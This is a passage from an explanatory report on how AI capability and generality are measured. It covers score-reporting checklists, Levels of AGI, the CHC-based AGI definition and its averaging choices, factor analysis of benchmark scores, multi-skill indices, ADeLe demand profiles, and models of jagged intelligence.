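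It's reasonable to test an old model as long as the conclusion is about that model. But an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study used a small model with its reasoning turned off. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know how many of the findings would change with a better model, because they didn't repeat any of the tests.

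If an older model succeeded at a task, the best current models probably can too. A failed attempt gives only a lower bound on what the older model could do, and an even weaker one on what its successors can do.

### What a score report has to state

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist for authors and want journals to enforce it. To compare two scores, readers need at least the following details.

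- **Model and date.** The exact version, and when the test took place. A name like "ChatGPT" covers models of very different ability.
- **Effort.** The reasoning setting. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.
- **Setup.** The instructions, tools and software, and what the system could remember between steps. ARC Prize's results page puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard setup in the same column as Gemini 4 Argon's adapted 97.46%, so some of the apparent progress comes from the change of setup.
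- **Attempts.** How many the system got, and whether the score is the average, the best, or the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded.
- **Budget.** The limits on time and tokens, and the total cost.
- **Questions.** Which set the evaluators used. With the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones.
- **Grading.** Who or what marked the answers, and how refusals and crashes counted. On Humanity's First Exam, treating these as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4% on the strictest measure.
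- **Uncertainty and human baseline.** The margin of error, and who the people in any comparison were, what tools they had and how many attempts they got.

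## Scoring breadth against a list of human abilities

Measuring how broadly an AI system performs requires a list of what it should be able to do. One way to make the list is to name the abilities that a capable adult has, then test the system on each and count how many it has. Researchers who do this usually want to know how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define, roughly, as AI that can do the whole range of mental tasks that people can.

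### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating an AI system's performance and generality separately. Performance is how well the system does compared with skilled adults, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Example that does one kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
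| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | Stockfish |

Every level also has a general version. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI", because they were competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks.

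The scheme defines performance precisely but generality only vaguely. It doesn't specify which tasks count, how many a system must pass, or whether any are compulsory. Morris and colleagues leave these questions to future research. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either.

Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, the 50th on another 25, and only an unskilled person's level on the last 15. If a system must perform at a rating's level on more than half the tasks to earn that rating, this one is an Expert AGI. If the threshold is 80%, it is a Competent AGI, and if the threshold is 90%, it is only an Emerging AGI.

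### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 33 researchers, set pass marks for a list of abilities. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of mental test results.

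The main method behind the theory is factor analysis, in which researchers give many different tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember lists of digits well usually remember lists of words well too, one underlying ability may explain both. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

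Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a competition geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
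| Working memory | answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | decide whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
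| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing.

### How a system earns points

Most points depend on passing a fixed mark. To earn both science points, a system needs top scores in two of the physics, chemistry and biology Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take. One reasoning point requires fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Up to four more come from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles given once in words and once in pictures. On each version, the system earns nothing below the human median, 1 point from there to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that.

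Scoring by pass marks can miss progress. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of remembering where things are in a space. The definition requires more than 90% on a small version of MindCube, so this improvement wouldn't have earned a point.

The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and passing a named benchmark usually isn't enough. That makes the definition harder to saturate or train for than an ordinary benchmark, but two careful graders could give the same system different totals.

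The human standard is also unclear. A score of 100 represents somebody who has mastered everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. Burnell and colleagues object that existing tests of progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. An ordinary educated adult would probably score below 100, so GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean that it had 57% of such a person's abilities.

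### The zero for long-term memory

The storage tasks test whether a system remembers things a colleague would remember easily, such as last weekend's film, a user's preferences, or a formatting standard from earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero because, as Khoja and Hiscott explain, its training had ended and it retained nothing from one session to the next.

Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering could close every gap except memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Full marks in the other nine domains would give only 90, so such a model would need more than half the points for memory storage. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more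 confident.

The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that nobody can forecast this, because a score of zero provides no trend to extrapolate. That is a good reason not to date the breakthrough, but the trend may be missing partly because of the pass marks. A test that measured how much a system recalls after an hour, a day and a month could show improvement long before the system passed.

The definition's official website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its scores are more than a year out of date. Current models would surely do better. GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to changing rules. The definition links that ability to the ARC-AGI-3 games, where scores have since risen sharply. GPT-5 also lost four points for hallucinations, and Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of wrong guesses suggests progress there. Vision probably remains a weakness, since it caused most of the errors on Humanity's First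 Exam. These results don't give a new total, because those tests have different tasks and pass marks.

### Google DeepMind's list

Burnell and colleagues proposed a different list of ten faculties in March 2026. Eight are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

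The framework would show where a system falls among a large sample of adults on each faculty, without combining the results into one score. The tests would be private, and an independent organisation would audit them. The only profiles published so far are for imaginary systems. According to the framework paper, current benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's announcement of the framework included a public competition to build the missing tests.

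Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They still recommend measuring it. Removing speed from Hendrycks and colleagues' list would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%.

One of their imaginary systems is above the human median on all ten faculties, which they describe as matching at least half the sample. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. The real share would be larger because human abilities are correlated.

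### When one ability is missing

The definition's total is the ordinary average of the ten domain scores. If a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in one, its average is 90%. The geometric average instead multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100 × 100 × … × 100 × 0)^(1/10) = 0

Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, warning that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

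Which average is more useful depends on how many abilities each task needs. Suppose every task needs k of the ten abilities, every combination is equally common, and nothing can replace a missing ability. The share of tasks that the system can do is then

1 − k/10

A system that scores 100% on nine of ten abilities and zero on the tenth can do 90% of tasks that need one ability each, which equals its ordinary average. If each task needs two abilities, the system can do 80%, because 36 of the 45 possible pairs avoid the missing ability. The share falls to 50% when each task needs five abilities, and to zero, which equals the geometric average, when each needs all ten. The ordinary average therefore suits short, separate tasks, while the geometric average suits work that draws on all the abilities at once.

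A strong skill can make up for a missing one only if there is another way to do the task. A system that can't remember yesterday's meeting can read a transcript of it. But a system that receives no sound can't use mathematical skill to work out who is speaking. Burnell and colleagues expect weaknesses to have predictable effects, such as systems that plan poorly struggling with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to test this.

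### A score for coherence

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

average(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric average, and at −1 it is the harmonic average, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. The table shows what happens when nine domains are at 100% and the tenth varies.

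| Tenth domain | Ordinary | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Fourati's coherence score is the mean of all these averages as p goes from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58%. (He used a slightly different total for GPT-5 from the 57% that the definition now gives.)

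To avoid dividing by zero, he replaces each score of 0 with a millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric average is then 16%, although with a true zero it would be 0. The coherence score is less sensitive to this substitution but still depends heavily on very low scores. Applied to the definition's current figures, his formula gives GPT-5 about 23%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of 0, a difference no user would notice, the result would be about 36%.

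The score also depends on how finely the list is divided. GPT-5 gets 7 out of 10 for reasoning because the points for that ability's five parts are added together. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric average of those parts would be only 19%, because GPT-5 failed the adaptation test. With enough subdivisions, almost every person would also score zero on some part and so have a geometric average of zero.

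Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is fairly close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things. The specialised competition entry that has since solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles surely isn't broader than GPT-5. The coherence score is more useful for checking how much a total depends on high scores offsetting low ones, and Fourati himself recommends reporting it alongside the ordinary average.

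### Abilities that go together in people

Factor analysis of human test scores shows how people differ. If two skills nearly always go together in people, a psychologist can test one and infer the other. That inference can fail badly for a machine. GPT-5, for example, got its three speed points for reading, writing and arithmetic, which it does faster than people, and got none for the other seven speed tests, which include reaction time and moving a pointer.

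The pattern puzzles show a similar split. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on text versions of the puzzles than on the original images. The models therefore probably struggled to see the patterns rather than to reason about them, and a single score for inductive reasoning would have hidden this.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They test the puzzles in both forms, and they acknowledge that reasoning tests, which strongly predict how people do on other tests, may not do so for AI. They therefore give reasoning no more weight than any other domain. But equal weighting only determines how much each domain counts, and the boundaries between domains are still based on human abilities. Researchers can instead estimate the dimensions of ability from AI systems' scores.

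Chollet's distinction between having a skill and learning one quickly applies to these exams too. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper on the Mensa Foundation's website, similarly argues that current training and testing produce evidence of achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues require checks for memorisation, such as rewording the questions. These checks can expose memorised answers, but they can't show how much practice a genuine skill required.

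### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally because they wanted to emphasise breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable, and the choice changes the total a lot. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would score 44%.

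With equal weights, an ability's share of the total also depends on how the list divides abilities into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory accounts for 30% of the total. Combining those three into one would leave eight equally weighted domains and reduce memory's share to 12.5%.

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and better in seven, so it comes out ahead under any set of positive weights. The profile is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 was the broader system by this list, but only weak evidence that it was halfway to AGI, because that conclusion depends on the weights.

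### Tools that stand in for abilities

In several tests, Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools. They use the term "capability contortions" for ways of covering a weakness with a strength. For example, a model without lasting memory can reread a huge record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails once a task has built up weeks of context, and that a search tool can't replace learning from experience.

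The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* questions why written step-by-step reasoning doesn't count as a contortion too. Such reasoning uses a model's skill with language to make up for weak logic, and GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that allowed it. The post also rejects inefficiency as the criterion, since normal language-model training could count as an inefficient workaround.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They recognise that tools can spoil a test. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz measures searching rather than memory. At a minimum, they want the people it is compared with to have the same tools.

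Turning tools off makes sense when researchers want to know why a model fails. A realistic task that allows any method is a better test of what a system can do. For example, a memory test could ask about something the system learned a month and 1,000 conversations earlier. A system that answers correctly from well-kept notes has the capability, while one that depends on rereading everything will probably fail even if rereading is allowed.

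### What people can't do

An AI system scored against a list of human abilities gets no credit for most of what only machines can do. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and say future versions of their list will need to include such abilities. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition isn't quite consistent here, because it awards points for generating realistic images and short videos, which no well-educated adult can do unaided.

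The cap on scores also hides how far a model's strongest abilities reach. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the models that have since proved famous open problems can't score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cap is deliberate, because they want to measure human-level AI rather than the combined knowledge of every expert. They also leave out physical skills and acknowledge that their examples are specific to English.

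The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" for AI that is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. Such a system could transform mathematics without ever scoring close to 100% on a list of human abilities. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* supports her criticism of the idea that AI must progress in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence.

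The LessWrong post makes a related distinction between claiming that some AGIs would score 100% and claiming that all of them would. It imagines a system of four parts that are unimpressive separately but think well together. The system might fail if a tester disabled any one of them. A very high score on a good list of human abilities would be strong evidence of breadth. A low score shows that a system lacks some human abilities, but it may still do a wide range of useful things in other ways.

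## Measuring generality from patterns in the scores

Researchers who use a list of human abilities decide in advance what a broad system must be able to do. Researchers can also give systems many tasks and look for breadth in the pattern of results. They can check whether one system succeeds consistently on tasks up to some level of difficulty, or whether systems that score higher on some tasks also tend to score higher on others.

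### A metric for a single system

A metric from 2021 measures generality separately from capability. The evaluator assigns each task a difficulty, then plots the system's success rate against difficulty. A perfectly general system succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject, and fails at everything harder. It needn't be very capable, since an assistant that could do every simple task and nothing else would count as perfectly general.

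If ψ(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h,

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 × ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the curve. The integral in the second formula weights each success by the task's difficulty, so a system that succeeds at hard tasks but fails easy ones has a larger spread. The three agents below face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

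| Agent | Capability | ∫ h ψ(h) dh | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Solves half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 |

The first agent has no spread, so its generality is infinite. The third has the lowest generality possible for an agent with this capability. On a normalised version of the metric, the three agents score 1, 0 and −1.

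As long as success never rises with difficulty, we can treat a system as if it had a difficulty limit in each subject, below which it always succeeds and above which it always fails. Capability is the average of those limits, and spread is their standard deviation. The second agent could have a limit of 10 in half the subjects and 0 in the other half, which gives an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.

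However, the second agent could also be an erratic generalist that succeeds on a random half of its attempts in every subject. The metric gives it the same spread either way. To tell a specialist from an erratic generalist, evaluators have to compare scores across subjects and repeat the tasks.

The metric also shows that the comparison of systems A and B in the first section lacked the difficulty of the tasks. Both systems averaged 62% over five tasks. Suppose each task covers one unit of difficulty, from 0 to 5, and B does slightly worse as the tasks get harder.

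| System | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A, if its two weak tasks are the hardest | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| A, if its two weak tasks are the easiest | 3.1 | 3.3 |

System A, which has uneven scores, is the more general system if it fails only at hard tasks and the less general one if it fails at easy tasks.

In experiments, capability often did not predict generality. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the correlation between the two was only 0.03, and about 13% of them had more trouble with the easy mazes than with the hard ones. In a test where the task was to complete letter sequences, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions scored well but were less general than most people, because they failed simple sequences that followed other rules.

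The metric's main weakness is that the ranking depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. When researchers compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, the program that ranked as most general was different under two reasonable measures of difficulty. For language models, evaluators can choose between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. A model that can prove theorems but miscounts coffee mugs looks very uneven if difficulty is based on what people find hard. The same model looks more general if difficulty is based on models' failure rates, because counting mugs is then rated as a hard task.

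### The common factor

Researchers use factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, to look for generality in the scores of a population of test-takers. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others.

A closely related method, principal component analysis, starts by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variation is

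share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 73%. With no correlation, it is 10%, which is simply one test's share.

The first component usually explains 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). It tends to explain more in language models. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, but also found that up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

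A model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another nearly as well when the two cover different subjects as when they cover the same one. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, and found a median of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half the variation. The analysis used the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores from the five most similar cases.

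The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of acting as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst struggled to interpret this pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

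A model with a high score on this component is worse at mathematics, relative to its work as an agent, than its general level would suggest, though it may still be good at mathematics in absolute terms. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current versions of Claude. But the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on at the time, which makes it more believable than the statistics alone would.

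### Does the common factor show general ability?

Epoch AI calls its two possible explanations for correlated scores the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a developer who improves one underlying ability improves everything. In the contingent world, developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's success with agents didn't come with exceptional performance in mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might still be getting a lot of improvement on other tasks.

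The difference matters for forecasts because, in the contingent world, progress stays broad only while companies can afford to pay for it in every field.

Trends over time also inflate the common factor. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released at the same time, but both improve at a steady rate. If that improvement accounts for nine tenths of the variation in each score, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.9. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both grow with age. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025. Models that many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

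Krakauer therefore divided the models by era and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the next six months, and 64% for later ones. The decline looks like growing specialisation as reasoning models arrived, but the last group contained only four models, and MMLU, one of the four benchmarks, was nearly saturated by then. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

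*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined the role of model size using a large public collection of results. In an ordinary factor model, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn determine the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model fitted the data better, even after accounting for its complexity. It also predicted results on unseen tasks better than methods that estimate abilities from scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to model size.

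The common factor can still reflect real breadth. If making a model larger improves it at everything, the larger model is broader. But given Kearns's result, a good score in one subject may predict scores in the others much less well among models of roughly the same size than the correlation across all models suggests.

A better test of the two worlds would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If general ability is deep, the models that lead elsewhere should lead there too. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training. ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to being such a test. The leading models scored near zero at its launch, which was evidence against the idea that their general ability would carry over to anything new, but those scores couldn't show whether the usual ranking held.

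### People and models on the same scale

Most people do very well on ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. Many language models show the opposite pattern. As with systems A and B, giving each person and each model a single ability score can't explain both results, however hard the two benchmarks are.

An index from September 2026 solves this by giving every test-taker four skills. Its creators started from Epoch AI's benchmark data, added other results, and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score is

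g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

where each θ is one of the test-taker's skills, each a is the weight that the benchmark gives to that skill, d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from blind guessing.

For example, a puzzle test might use only the first skill and a four-option science exam only the second, each with a difficulty of 2 and a weight of 1. A person with skills of 3 and 0 would score 73% on the puzzles and 34% on the exam. A model with skills of 1 and 4 would score 27% and 91%.

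The calculation used no description of the four skills. The creators named them afterwards by looking at which benchmarks drew almost entirely on a single skill.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | science exams, FrontierMath | above every human group |
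| Agentic capabilities | long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | older exams, such as OpenBookQA | unknown, because nobody had tested them |

Models have since improved a lot on ARC-AGI-3, so the first row is probably out of date. The exams in the second row mostly reward recall across a whole field, which makes that result less impressive than it looks. Chemistry PhDs scored only 43% on one of the chemistry tests, while the best model scored 81%.

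The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a one-skill version did. But only 6% of the possible pairings of a test-taker and a benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four skills. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of skills.

The creators therefore added two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every skill, and similarly for other pairs of human groups. The second is that each new model in a family is probably better than its predecessor, especially after a long gap. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four skills, but four runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence and close to overtaking every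 human group on agentic work. Both placements fit the scores equally well.

The first assumption is also a problem for using the index to compare how general people and models are. Under this assumption, people who are better at one thing are at least as good at everything else, which is close to what a study of human generality would test.

Another assumption is that skills add up, so a strength can make up for a weakness. When the index's creators required a test-taker to have every skill a benchmark uses, the calculation did not converge on an answer. We therefore can't tell from the index how badly a missing skill would limit a system.

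### Profiles from rated demands

Every method based on correlations also has the drawback that the abilities it finds depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this with a method called ADeLe, which rates what each question demands before looking at any model's score. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

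The researchers wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model rates each question on each rubric from 0 to 5 or above. For example, a question about someone who doesn't know that her marble has been moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and gave them to 15 language models.

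A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Because nearly every question makes several demands, the calculation for level 3 on one scale uses only questions that don't exceed level 3 on any other. The resulting profile can explain individual failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

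The ratings also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. One civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on most other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, says that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the two demand very different levels of reasoning. This explains some of the contradictory claims about whether AI can reason.

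Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They compared it with a program that used only numerical summaries of the question's words and with a language model trained to make the same predictions. Each score below is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random question the tested model got right than to a random one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

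| New to the predictor | Rated demands | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Rated demands have the largest advantage where prediction is hardest, which suggests that they capture something about the questions that carries over to new tests. Even so, a score of 0.75 is far from reliable. The drop was largest for reasoning models, with the score for OpenAI's o1 falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

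According to Microsoft's summary, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is a score of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's performance on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of predictions that were correct. That share can also be misleading, because o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success for it would be right 84% of the time.

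The battery has very few questions at level 5, where the best of the 15 models still succeeded fairly often. Current models would probably do too well for the battery to locate many of their limits. The researchers suggest extending each scale with a second rubric from 5 to 10, which would need much harder questions.

### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapted the method to assess which work suits which system. They began with 18 mental capabilities and had two language models rate how much nearly 20,000 questions demanded of each. They dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings differed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight because hard questions tend to demand several capabilities at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one caused a failure.

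The six systems tested, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles with very similar shapes. All did best on knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning and reasoning about objects. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning and combining information.

Comparisons between systems are more trustworthy than comparisons between capabilities. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a level-4 demand on one capability is as hard as a level-4 demand on another. If the rubric for reasoning about objects happens to be stricter, every system will look weak at it, which will make their profiles look alike. The tests were also mostly text, which is an odd way to measure an understanding of objects.

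The researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work to find out what jobs require. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job, then divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most for each activity. A system's suitability is the geometric average of its capabilities, weighted by the employees' points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. Most activities put heavy weight on the same few capabilities, so the system with the best overall profile nearly always wins. The scores are useful for choosing between systems but not for deciding whether to use one at all, because the employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands. A receptionist, for example, may need memory all day without ever needing an exceptional one. The scores therefore can't be read as chances of success, and Prunty and colleagues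 didn't check them against real work.

### Jaggedness

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, when they first released their experiment with consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* credits the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gives the idea a mathematical form.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks are close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. The true answers wander randomly between those points, so the AI's error is largest in the middle of a gap. For a task at position x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

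(x − a) × (b − x) / (b − a)

In the middle of a gap of length 2, this is 0.5. In the middle of a gap of length 8, it is 2.

The paper compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the gap a user lands in is, on average, twice as long as the overall average. An evaluator who gives every gap equal weight will therefore underestimate how often users have problems. A test that sampled tasks the way users do would avoid this mistake.

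Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is safer, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and take up 80% of the distance. In this model, scaling up an AI system reduces its errors without making it less jagged. That conclusion depends on new knowledge being added in the same uneven pattern as the old. A company that looks for the largest gaps in its system's knowledge and trains on those would make the system more even, and companies have good reason to do that once customers complain.

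Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, looked for jaggedness in a task with no maximum score. They asked 30 versions of 19 models to propose as many different ideas as possible for each of 155 scientific questions, and stopped each run when an idea was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. Scores correlated at 0.76 with those on a similar test of general creativity, but the two tests ranked the models differently. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, producing dozens of ideas for some and very few for others.

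That last result is weaker evidence of growing jaggedness than it seems. Counts with a higher average usually vary more, so a model that averages 30 ideas will tend to have a wider range than one that averages 5, even if the two are equally uneven relative to their averages. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Researchers still know little about why particular gaps appear. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied this question using an artificial task whose necessary steps are known. A small neural network had to predict the next board in a sequence, which required calculating sums from the current board and keeping track of a hidden mode set by earlier boards. As the network learned to make these predictions, it became better at calculating some sums than others, which explained some of its wrong predictions. Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task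 requires in a large commercial model, so they can't yet trace its failures in the same way.

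## Sampling the range of paid work

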